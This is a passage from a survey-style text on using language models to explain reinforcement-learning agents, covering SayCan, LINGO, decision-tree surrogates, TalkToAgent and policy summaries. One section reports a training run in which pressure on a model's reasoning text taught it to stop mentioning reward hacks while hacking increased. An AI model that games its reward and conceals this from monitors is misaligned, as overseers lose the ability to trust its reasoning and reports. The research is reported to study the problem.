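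SayCan has an even clearer link to the world. The robot has a fixed list of skills, and a language model estimates how useful each one would be as the next step towards an instruction. A second estimate, learned from the robot's experience, gives the chance that the skill will succeed in the current situation. SayCan multiplies the two and carries out the skill with the highest product:

score = P(skill is a useful next step) × P(skill succeeds now)

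With invented numbers for Unlock, the choice at the start of an episode might look like this:

| Skill | Useful next step | Succeeds now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Pick up the key | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Turn around | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The language model alone would have sent the robot to a locked door. The second column of numbers prevents this, and "grounding" in the SayCan paper's title refers to that column. The column gives one probability per skill and doesn't predict what the room will look like afterwards, so it isn't a symbolic simulator. That term fits the PDDL models that Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write much better.

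SayCan's scores also come close to a faithful local explanation, although nobody designed them as one. For example, the explanation "The robot fetched the key because opening the door was likely to fail" follows from the calculation that selected the action. It includes only reasons used in that calculation, though it leaves both probabilities unexplained.

Admoni and colleagues are right that all this text is local. They are also right about grounding if they mean evidence about the agent, which readers of explanations need. An observation that confirms the key is in hand keeps the agent's next move sensible, but it doesn't confirm that the agent picked up the key for the reason it wrote down. Admoni and colleagues describe such applications better in an earlier version of the paper, where they write that these mostly treat language models "as agents or environment models, not as explainers".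 ReAct, Voyager and SayCan were meant to complete tasks rather than explain an agent.

### Commentary by an outsider

Work on commentary predates today's chatbots. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) tried to generate the explanation a human player might have given for an agent's move. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river, and paired the spoken reasons with the game situations.

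They then trained a neural network, of the kind used for translating between languages, to translate the agent's states and actions into English. Given a state with a car approaching and the action "wait", the network might produce "I'm letting the car go past before I jump."

The car and the wait in that sentence are real, because the state and action come from the agent, but the reason comes from people who were in similar situations. If the agent waited because its network assigns a low value to any square next to a moving object, or because of a quirk in its training, the translation would probably be the same. The method is designed to produce plausible reasons, so a better translation network would produce more natural human reasons that are not necessarily any closer to the agent's own.

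Such narration can still be useful. A person working beside a robot may only need to know that it has detected an approaching car, and a sentence in familiar terms conveys that faster than a table of values. But the first-person wording makes a reason taken from elsewhere sound like the agent's own account of why it acted.

Live commentary on driving has developed similarly. Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving cars, built its first commentator, LINGO-1, in 2023 with the help of drivers who explained their decisions aloud as they drove. LINGO-1 described and explained driving that it did not control. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, uses a single model to produce both the commentary and the car's planned path.

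The change affects what can be inferred from the commentary. When LINGO-1 attributes braking to a cyclist, it relies on the scene and on what drivers tend to mention in such scenes. LINGO-2's words and steering draw on the same internal processing, so a mention of the cyclist is at least a sign that the driving model detected one. But the same network can learn to brake from one set of cues and to comment from another. An experimenter could test for this by removing the cyclist from the images and checking whether the car still brakes and whether the commentary changes.

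### Is a model's account of itself true?

A language model that explains its own choice might draw on information that an outside commentator doesn't have. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used a simulation test with other language models in place of human readers.

Each model answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. Mayne and colleagues then found a similar case in the same dataset that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Five other language models predicted how the first model would answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 pairs of cases. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the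 explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has delivered 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy. The result also held when the predictors read the models' reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users.

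An explanation could help without containing any self-knowledge, because any sensible reason for an answer gives a predictor something to work with. Mayne and colleagues checked this by swapping in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family:

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
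|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Model families other than Gemma can write out reasoning before they answer, and their explanations may simply repeat it. Gemma 3 models don't write out reasoning first, so their advantage, though smaller, suggests they have some access to their own internal processes.

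The table also supports a less impressive reading, that most of the benefit came from reasons another capable model would have given for the same answer, since the outsiders' explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain. That is encouraging for outside explainers, but it probably doesn't apply to a MiniGrid agent. Two language models have learned from much of the same text and are likely to weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, whereas a small network trained only on tiles and rewards shares no such background with the language model that explains it.

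Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, every predictor that read the explanation got the new case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected it to carry on again.

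Random variation in the answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that a predictor given its most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

The models gave single answers to questions about short profiles, in a setting with no incentive to mislead. The explanations came before or after the answer at random, so the main results don't separate reasoning text from self-explanation. The results are good evidence that a model's account of itself contains real information, but don't show what happens when training puts pressure on that account.

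Google has an example of such pressure from a training run in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning. Training that discourages signs of reward hacking in the reasoning may reduce the hacking, or it may just teach the model not to mention it.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

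A supervisor who relied on the reasoning text would therefore have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. The falling number of admitted hacks would have looked like progress. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

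The two findings are compatible. Mayne and colleagues measured how informative explanations are on average when nothing depends on them, and Google's run shows how quickly a model can stop reporting a behaviour once its text affects the reward. Before relying on an agent's narration, it is worth checking whether training ever scored it. The narration itself is unlikely to show this, because even at the end of Google's run the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks and would have seemed candid to a reader.

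### From single steps to a strategy

Fifty runs of a narrating agent in Unlock, at about 20 steps each, could produce a thousand thoughts. A researcher could count how many of them mention the key before the door, and how often the next action agrees with the thought. The disagreements would be the most valuable, because in those cases the written reason can't fully explain the action. Used this way, narration is extra data in the trajectory, to be checked against the actions.

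The count would miss any habit that the agent never puts into words. Suppose it turns left at nine junctions out of ten. At one junction it writes that the key might be on the left, at another that the right side looks blocked, and at a third that it hasn't tried the left yet. Each reason is sensible, but none mentions the preference for turning left that the recorded actions would clearly show.

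If each run starts with an empty context, the agent is also badly placed to notice a pattern across fifty runs, such as a tendency to turn left, because it has no record of the other 49. If asked for its overall strategy, it would no doubt answer fluently, but the answer would rest on the current run, the rules of the game and perhaps some knowledge of its own tendencies. Mayne and colleagues tested such self-knowledge only for single answers. If the researcher supplies the records of all fifty runs, the model has better evidence, but it is then doing the same job as any outside explainer with the same records.

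Voyager goes further because it keeps its skill library from one task to the next and can even use it in a new Minecraft world. The library can show a reader that Voyager has a program for making an iron sword, and that this program depends on an earlier one for mining. It reliably lists what the agent can do, but it doesn't show the agent's priorities, such as whether it makes a sword or looks for food when it is hungry and a zombie is near. To learn those, one would have to study the order of the tasks it chose over many runs.

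The trained agents in Unlock and Crafter produce no such text. Their policies output only an action, one of 7 in Unlock and one of 17 in Crafter. A language model that explains them starts in the same position as the Frogger translator. It has states, actions and many reasons that people give for acting, but it needs further evidence about the policy to tell which of those reasons apply.

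## How can a language model explain one decision of another agent?

A simplified copy of the policy can supply some of that evidence. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate an agent, extracted the rules the tree applied to a single decision, and had GPT-4 turn them into a short explanation. They extended the work in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). In TalkToAgent, a system from September 2025, language models also choose an analysis tool to suit the user's question and run it on the policy before describing the result.

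### Copying the policy into a tree

The tree is a surrogate model that reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Zhang and colleagues look for the tree π̂ that disagrees least with the agent's policy π*:

π̂ = arg min E[L(s, a, π)], over all trees π in Π

Here Π is the set of permitted trees, s is a state the agent encounters, a is the action it takes there, and L is the penalty for a tree whose action differs from a. If the penalty is 1 for a different action and 0 for the same one, the best tree is the one whose action matches the agent's most often.

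A tree that learns only from the agent's recorded runs can go wrong once it is in control. Suppose it makes one bad turn in Unlock and ends up in a corner that the agent never enters. No recording covers that corner, so the next move is a guess, and the errors pile up. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an algorithm that fills these gaps:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and train a tree on them.
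2. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the agent's policy would do in those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new tree on all the data and return to step 2.

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as needing only observed states and actions, but step 3 also needs the agent's actions in states it never reached, which a log of past runs doesn't include. Their first version trained the tree on recorded runs alone. *ReShap* (2026) describes a newer method that does the same, on the grounds that this keeps the copy faithful to the agent's actual behaviour. This is sensible for explaining decisions the agent has made, though DAgger's extra states matter more for questions about situations it hasn't met.

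### From the tree to a sentence

To explain an action, a program starts at the root of the tree, follows the branch that fits the current state at each test, and stops at a leaf. The tests along the way, with their results, form the decision path. Templates turn each result into a plain statement, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", and the statements go into a prompt with four parts:

1. a description of the environment and the possible actions
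2. an explanation of what a decision path is
3. three worked examples by a human expert
4. the path and the action to explain

Only the last part changes from one decision to the next, and the program fills it in. The description of the environment also has to correct some of GPT-4's assumptions, for example that rubble blocks movement.

In one worked example, from a simulated search-and-rescue mission, an engineer moves east from room (0, 2) to room (1, 2). The path has 32 conditions, and most are uninformative, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 3)". The expert points to the rubble in room (2, 2), one room further east, and suggests that the engineer is on its way to remove it. None of the conditions includes a purpose. Like the expert, the language model has to find the few conditions that matter and guess what the agent is trying to achieve.

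In their first paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the agent "may" have reasoned with these rules, since the tree is only an approximation. But in their prompt, they told the language model, without this qualification, that the agent chose to look at these features.

### One move, two strategies

The search-and-rescue world has 20 rooms in a grid of four columns and five rows. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. They see only the rooms they are in, but they remember and share what they have found. Zhang and colleagues wrote three strategies for the pair. Under Search, they explore every room before they go back for rubble and victims. Under Rescue, they deal with rubble and victims as they find them. Under Fixed, they ignore everything and follow a set route.

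In one of the paper's examples, the engineer is in room (1, 0) and moves east. Both Search and Rescue can produce this move, but the decision paths behind it differ. With invented details for the other rooms, they might look like this:

| | Search | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the path | Room (0, 0) has been explored; room (3, 0) has not | Room (1, 0) has no rubble; room (2, 1) has rubble |
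| Likely explanation | The engineer is heading for an unexplored room | The engineer is heading for rubble |
| Next move, from room (2, 0) | East again | South |

Conditions missing from the path are informative too. The Search path doesn't test for rubble, which suggests that the engineer is ignoring the rubble it knows about. Someone who saw only the current state and the move east couldn't tell the two strategies apart.

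### How accurate the explanations were

Zhang and colleagues compared three inputs to the language model: the decision path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, and the current state and move alone. All the agents were hand-written programs, so the researchers knew the purpose of every move and could generate a correct explanation to compare with the model's.

In the automatic test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling wrote explanations for the rescue mission, Pacman, and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent walks to a red ball among other objects. GPT-4o then ranked the three explanations of each decision by comparing them with the correct one, over 100 decisions per setting. A random ranking would put each input first a third of the time.

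Explanations based on the path were usually the most correct, but the results varied widely. GPT-3.5's were the most correct for 80% of BabyAI decisions. GPT-4's were the most correct for 32% of Pacman decisions, compared with 40% for explanations written without evidence. In Pacman, the obvious guess that the player wants food and avoids ghosts is probably right most of the time.

A ranking can't show how often the best explanation was true, so a human expert also scored GPT-4's explanations of the rescue mission. The scores are the same as in *Understanding Your Agent*, so they describe the GPT-4 of 2023. The expert divided the decisions by whether the agent would reach its goal on the next step (short-term) or later (long-term), and treated as ambiguous those that fit both Search and Rescue. This table gives the share of explanations that identified the strategy, with 20 decisions for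 each group under Search and Rescue:

| Actual strategy | Kind of decision | Decision path | States and actions | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Long-term | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue | Short-term | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue | Ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | Long-term | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search | Short-term | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search | Ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | All | 80% | 5% | 0% |

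The strongest evidence for the method comes from the ambiguous decisions under Search. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of them with the path, but in none without it because it assumed that the agents were following Rescue. Guessing at random between the two strategies would have been right about half the time. The path also reduced hallucinations, which are statements that the evidence doesn't support. They appeared in 0% to 15% of explanations with the path, depending on the group, compared with 12% to 60% of explanations without evidence and about half of those based on states and actions.

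But the inputs differed in more than the evidence they contained. The path was written in English sentences, while the states were written as rows of ones and zeros to save space. In the first version, the prompt had room for only five pairs of states and actions. For the rescue mission, only the prompt with the path included a warning that the agent might not act optimally, which could help a model that would otherwise assume Rescue. These differences may explain some of the gap between 90% and 0%. Current language models can read far longer inputs, so the comparison is worth repeating with hundreds of recorded moves in plain English.

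The path was also less useful for identifying the exact room the agent was heading for. For long-term decisions under Search, GPT-4 named the right goal only 25% of the time. For short-term decisions, it was right 70% of the time with the path, 95% with states and actions, and 90% with no evidence.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. With the path, it was right 80% to 95% of the time in five of the six Search and Rescue groups. In the sixth, short-term Rescue goals, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 75% with states and actions and 65% with no evidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to the path being local. The rules that lead the engineer to clear rubble now, for example, have little to do with where it goes next. This can't be the whole reason, because short-term Search goals have the same problem and GPT-4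 still scored 80% on them. Perhaps a Search path helps more with prediction because it lists rooms that are still unexplored.

Under Fixed, prediction and understanding came apart. GPT-4 predicted 65% of next actions from states and actions, having picked up that the agent moved north and south, but identified the strategy only 5% of the time. With the path it identified the strategy 80% of the time and predicted only 40% of the actions. (Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, who predicted the agent's moves better with them.)

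### When the tree is right for the wrong reason

The trees chose the same action as the policy in 83% to 100% of cases in the rescue mission, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the mismatches in the rescue mission to the tree's lack of memory. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the policy disagree, so about a quarter of decisions in BabyAI would go unexplained.

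This check can miss a wrong reason when the predicted action is right. Suppose a tree had mistakenly learned Rescue from an engineer that follows Search. In room (1, 0) both would go east, so the check would pass, and the language model would wrongly explain that the engineer was heading for rubble. The check is weakest in ambiguous states like this one, where the explanation matters most.

An experimenter could settle this case by changing the state. If the rubble were removed, an engineer that follows Rescue should change course, while one that follows Search should still go east. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) automates this kind of test. It searches for the smallest changes to a state that alter the agent's action, and maps the surrounding states in which the action stays the same. It consults the policy directly instead of a copy that could be wrong, but it works only where states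 consist of discrete parts. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far used counterfactual explanations of agents only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree needs structured inputs, such as "room 3 contains rubble", and can't work from raw images. They also acknowledge that the language model must already know the subject, and that the method works better with statements like "the robot went to the kitchen" than with a series of velocity commands. Nor do they claim that the explanation is guaranteed to match the agent's real decision process. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough mental models people have of their pets. That is fair if the user wants to know where a robot is going, but it isn't enough for someone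 who must decide whether the robot is safe in a situation that nobody has recorded.

Another limitation is that the test agents followed hand-written strategies. These made the scoring possible, but a programmer's rules are easy to express as a tree. A neural network trained by trial and error may have no strategy that simple to recover.

### From one path to several tools

The first version let users ask follow-up questions. One user asked why the medic had ignored a victim in room (2, 2). Working only from the path in its prompt, GPT-4 replied that either the observation had missed the victim or the medic had not taken it into account. A "what if" question is even harder, because a changed state may lead down a branch of the tree that is not in the prompt.

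In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) answer such questions by running the alternative in a simulator. They tested the system on an agent, a trained neural network, that controls four water tanks. Two pumps supply the tanks, and the upper two tanks drain into the lower two. Every 20 seconds the agent sets the voltage of each pump to keep the lower tanks at target levels, which change every 800 seconds. It observes the four water levels and how far each lower tank is from its target. Because the tanks are connected, correcting the level in one lower tank disturbs the level in the other.

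Five copies of GPT-4.1 with different instructions share the work:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Reads the question, selects a tool and fills in settings such as the time |
| Coder | Writes any program that the tool needs |
| Evaluator | Checks that a generated control program does what the user asked |
| Debugger | Reads error messages and advises the coder |
| Explainer | Describes the resulting plots in terms of tanks and pumps |

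For example, if a user asks which variable mattered most at 4,020 seconds, the coordinator calls the attribution tool with that time. It sends questions about the agent's long-term aim to a tool that breaks down the expected reward, and questions about alternatives to one of three counterfactual tools. If no tool fits, the coordinator returns an error.

### Which input moved the pump?

The attribution tool is based on Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input takes its actual value, over every order in which the inputs could be filled in. Suppose pump 1 runs at 4 volts on average. With only tank 2's error at its current value the policy would choose 7 volts, with only tank 1's error it would choose 5, and with both it chooses 9 (all invented numbers). Then

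tank 2's share = ((7 − 4) + (9 − 5)) / 2 = 3.5
tank 1's share = ((5 − 4) + (9 − 7)) / 2 = 1.5

The shares add up to 5, the difference between 9 volts and the average.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so Kim and colleagues use DeepSHAP, a faster method for neural networks. For each simple piece of the network, it computes a multiplier:

multiplier = input's contribution / (input's value − its average value)

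It then combines the multipliers layer by layer, much as the chain rule combines derivatives, and multiplies the result by the difference between the input and its average.

At 4,020 seconds, tank 2's error had the largest effect on pump 1 (+5.8), and tank 1's error had the largest effect on pump 2 (−1.35). This is direct evidence about the policy network, with no decision tree in between, but it is narrow. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) found earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning incorrect or incomplete, and argued that researchers had neglected the agent's performance. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), they distinguish an input's influence on the agent's behaviour, on its outcomes and on its predictions. Kim and colleagues' tool covers only behaviour,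 and an input could change the voltage a lot but make little difference to how well the agent controls the tanks.

### Splitting the expected reward

The second tool breaks down Q(s, a), the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

Here t counts the steps, k labels the parts of the reward, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 for this agent. The coder rewrites the reward function so that it returns its parts separately. For the tanks, these are a penalty for each lower tank's distance from its target and a small penalty for abrupt changes in voltage. A simulator then runs the policy forward and records when each penalty arrives. With invented rewards over three steps, the result might be:

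| Part of the reward | Now | Next step | Step after | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1's level | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2.90 |
| Tank 2's level | −10 | −4 | −1 | −14.41 |
| Change in voltage | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

When asked about the agent's long-term aim at 4,000 seconds, GPT-4.1 answered that the action was mainly meant to reduce tank 2's error, because that part of the reward was the most negative immediately afterwards. The negative reward doesn't support this conclusion, because the targets change at exactly 4,000 seconds and tank 2 would have been far from its new target whatever the agent did.

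Comparing the chosen action with another would be better evidence. If a different voltage would have helped tank 1 a little and hurt tank 2 a lot, the agent's choice would at least be consistent with putting tank 2 first. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier form of reward decomposition that compares pairs of actions in this way. Kim and colleagues note that their counterfactual runs could serve the same purpose.

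### Three kinds of "what if"

An action-based counterfactual holds the pump voltages at fixed values for a period. One user question was why the agent didn't hold pump 1 at 2.5 volts and pump 2 at 7.5 volts between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds. When those voltages were simulated, the levels in both lower tanks moved well away from their targets and the reward fell.

A behaviour-based counterfactual starts from a word such as "conservative" or "aggressive". The coordinator translates the word into a number α, which changes the agent's original voltages:

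new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (original voltage − previous new voltage)

With α below 1, the pump moves only part of the way towards the original voltage at each step. With α above 1, it overshoots. "Opposite" behaviour has a separate formula, which reflects the voltages around their starting value when α is −1:

new voltage = starting voltage + α × (original voltage − starting voltage)

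For a pump that starts at 5 volts, goes up to 8 for two steps and drops to 6, the formulas give:

| Step | Original | Conservative (α = 0.3) | Aggressive (α = 1.5) | Opposite (α = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.90 | 9.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.53 | 7.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.37 | 5.38 | 4 |

At step 1, the conservative pump's voltage changes by 0.3 × (8 − 5) = 0.9 volts and the aggressive pump's by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 volts. While the original voltage holds steady, each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − α. For α = 1.5 that factor is −0.5, so the pump's voltage alternates above and below the original as it settles. If α were above 2 or below 0, the gap would grow, which is why "opposite" needs its own formula.

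The answer depends on α, and GPT-4.1 chooses its value if the user only says "conservative". Values of 0.3 and 0.8 both count as conservative but could lead to quite different water levels. The formula also changes a fixed series of voltages, so the imagined conservative controller doesn't react when the water levels drift, as a real one would.

For a policy-based counterfactual, the coder writes a new controller. One request was for an on-off controller that runs a pump at 8 volts when the matching tank's error is negative and at 1 volt otherwise. The coder rejects requests for controllers more advanced than simple rules of this kind.

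All three counterfactuals help in judging whether the agent's choice was good, but they are weaker evidence of why the agent made it. The simulator needs only the voltages, so two agents that set the same voltages for different reasons would get the same comparison. The breakdown of expected reward has the same weakness, because it depends on what the agent does and not on how its network computes its actions. Of the system's tools, only the attribution tool examines the network's calculation.

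### What the tank experiments measured

Kim and colleagues ran a set of 90 questions ten times to test whether the coordinator chose the intended tool. They report 96.7% accuracy. Their detailed results for GPT-4.1 are 97.5% when the prompt included a few labelled examples and 96.6% when it only described the tools. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model they tested, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes were on requests that more than one tool could have handled, such as "keep the same action". GPT-4.1 also filled in the tools' settings, including α, correctly every time.

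The coder was tested on ten requests for new controllers, repeated seven times, and it failed a request if ten attempts produced no valid program. The debugger reduced both the failures and the average number of attempts. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error until it ran out of attempts. A program also had to satisfy the evaluator, another copy of GPT-4.1. The evaluator caught real mistakes, such as a controller that failed to turn a pump up to its maximum when the water was low. But if both copies misread the request in the same way, the wrong program could still have counted as a success.

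Routing accuracy measures whether a question reaches the right tool, but a correctly routed question can still get a false answer. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations only through a few examples. In one worrying example, a user asked about using opposite control to stop tank 1's level from first moving the wrong way. Kim and colleagues report that opposite control immediately reduced this effect in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. According to GPT-4.1's full answer, printed in the appendix, opposite control amplified the effect and destabilised both tanks. The two accounts agree that control got worse overall, but they conflict on whether the effect in tank 1 was reduced, which is what the user had asked about.

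The appendix also corrects an error in the attribution code. The main conclusions still held after the correction, but GPT-4.1 had described the faulty numbers as fluently as the correct ones.

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a harder test for explanation tools. A coding agent would use each tool to find and repair a fault in a reinforcement learning agent, and the repaired agent's reward would determine the tool's score. This would at least show whether a tool's output is useful, but as with ULTRA, a repair can work even if the diagnosis is wrong.

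### What each design trusts the language model to do

| Task | Decision-path method | TalkToAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evidence | A fixed program | The coordinator |
| Producing the evidence | The decision tree | Analysis tools, sometimes with code from the coder |
| Checking the evidence | A program compares the tree's action with the policy's | The evaluator, for generated controllers only |
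| Working out the agent's purpose | The language model | The explainer |

Zhang and colleagues give the language model only one task, but it is the hardest to check, because readers usually won't see the 32 conditions behind the explanation and would struggle to interpret them if they did. Kim and colleagues let GPT-4.1 make many more decisions, but most of them produce something people can inspect, such as the choice of tool, the value of α, the code or the plot. An engineer who knows the tanks could spot many of the errors.

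In both designs, the language model guesses the agent's purpose from the evidence, as in "the engineer is prioritising rubble" and "the agent is trying to correct tank 2". Neither system tests these guesses against the policy before showing them to the user. Such tests are possible, and Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a start in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* by converting explanations into explicit rules that they can evaluate.

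*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model choose the experiments as well. Before explaining the behaviour of, for example, a self-driving car, the model runs its own "what if" queries in a simulator. To test whether the car slowed down for a merging van, it can simulate the same scene without the van. The risk is that the model will test only its initial explanation and miss another possible cause, such as a traffic light further ahead.

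## How can a language model describe an agent's whole strategy?

Describing an agent's whole strategy requires reducing many runs to something short enough to take in. Before language models, researchers did this with video clips, graphs and sentence templates. Admoni and colleagues developed SySLLM, in which a language model reads the recorded runs and writes the description. In Terra and colleagues' approach, an ordinary program finds the patterns, and the language model only interprets the user's question.

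### Clips of important moments

Sports scouts judge players from videos of selected moments, and Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed doing the same for agents. Their program scores the importance of a state s by

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of its return after action a. A driver who misses a motorway exit loses a lot of time, so the approach to the exit scores high. A street corner scores low if the next turning is just as good.

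The program goes through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and keeps the five most important moments, replacing the least important of them whenever it finds a more important one. It shows each moment in a 40-step clip so that viewers also see what led up to it and what followed.

The five moments can turn out to be nearly identical, so Amir and Amir also built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares a new moment only with the most similar one in the collection. Suppose a full collection includes a narrow escape from a ghost, with importance 90, and Pac-Man eating a power pill, which lets him eat ghosts, with importance 40. A second escape then scores 80. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pill moment with the second escape, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the second escape only with the first and leave the collection unchanged, because 80 is lower than 90.

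In Amir and Amir's experiments, people watched clips of two agents and chose one to play for them. They picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of the game. The opening clips misled viewers, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and looked reckless. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further with the hardest pair of agents. However, viewers' confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy, perhaps because they couldn't know what a short summary had left out.

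The importance score also depends on the agent's own estimates, and a badly trained agent may not recognise a dangerous moment. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that agents of very different ability may act alike at the important moments, which makes their clips look alike too. In Unlock, most wrong moves add two steps, one to make and one to undo, and so lower the final reward by 0.9 × 2/70, or about 0.026, wherever they happen. The formula therefore barely distinguishes between moments there, unless a mistake sends the agent into a loop.

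Later researchers combined the clips with saliency maps or a breakdown of the expected reward, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). These additions explain individual clips rather than the pattern that connects them.

### A graph with English labels

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) turns an agent's policy into a graph. The user supplies predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a state, such as "holding the key". CAPS then takes up to 500 steps from the agent's runs and groups similar states with a clustering algorithm. It chooses a grouping that predicts the agent's transitions well but is simple enough to read. Each group becomes a node labelled using the user's predicates, and each arrow shows an action and how often it leads from one node to the other.

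For Unlock, one node might be "not holding the key and key not in view". An arrow for turning left might lead back to the same node 60% of the time and to "not holding the key and key in view" 40% of the time (these numbers are invented). In McCalmon and colleagues' study, people interpreted policies correctly 80% of the time with the graph and 10% of the time with the next best method.

A CAPS graph can describe only what the predicates cover. If nobody supplies the predicate "wall on the right", the graph can't show that an agent follows walls. The graph also doesn't give the agent's reasons. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that people using CAPS alone could not work out why an agent chose a particular action. *xSRL* adds estimates of future reward and of the risk of breaking a safety rule to each node, and marks each action as serving the task or safety. Both estimates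 are averages over all the states in the node, so a node can have a low risk estimate even if one of its states is dangerous.

### Questions answered from a template

In 2017, Hayes and Shah compared reviewing a robot's behaviour to debugging software, and let people ask questions such as "When do you open the door?" According to Terra and colleagues, Hayes and Shah's method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, converts every recorded state into true or false values for a set of predicates. It then collects the states in which the agent took the action and simplifies the description of those states with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure from circuit design. A template turns the result into a sentence.

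Suppose the agent toggled the door in two kinds of state:

| Holding the key | Door ahead | Wall on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The wall makes no difference, so the algorithm drops it, and the answer is "I toggle when I am holding the key and the door is ahead."

The method gives a combination that occurred once the same weight as one that occurred a thousand times. If the agent has turned left at least once in all eight combinations of these predicates, the condition for turning left simplifies to "always", which explains nothing. Terra and colleagues found this in two of their four test environments. The computation also grows quickly with the number of predicates n, roughly as 3ⁿ/n, which is about 5,900 for ten predicates and 174 million for twenty.

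### From recorded moves to a prompt

SySLLM needs no list of predicates from the user, but it does need captioners. In MiniGrid these are hand-written rules that turn each observation into a description of the visible objects and their positions, and each action into a phrase such as "turn left". Admoni and colleagues ran each MiniGrid agent for 50 episodes and stored the captions in what they call a textual experience buffer. Entries for Unlock might look like this:

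| Episode | Step | Observation | Next action | Reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A yellow key is two tiles ahead and one tile to the left. | Move forward | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | A yellow key is one tile ahead and one tile to the left. | Move forward | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 1 | 17 | The yellow door is open. | (blank) | 0.78 |

The buffer contains only recorded behaviour, with no action probabilities or other data from inside the policy.

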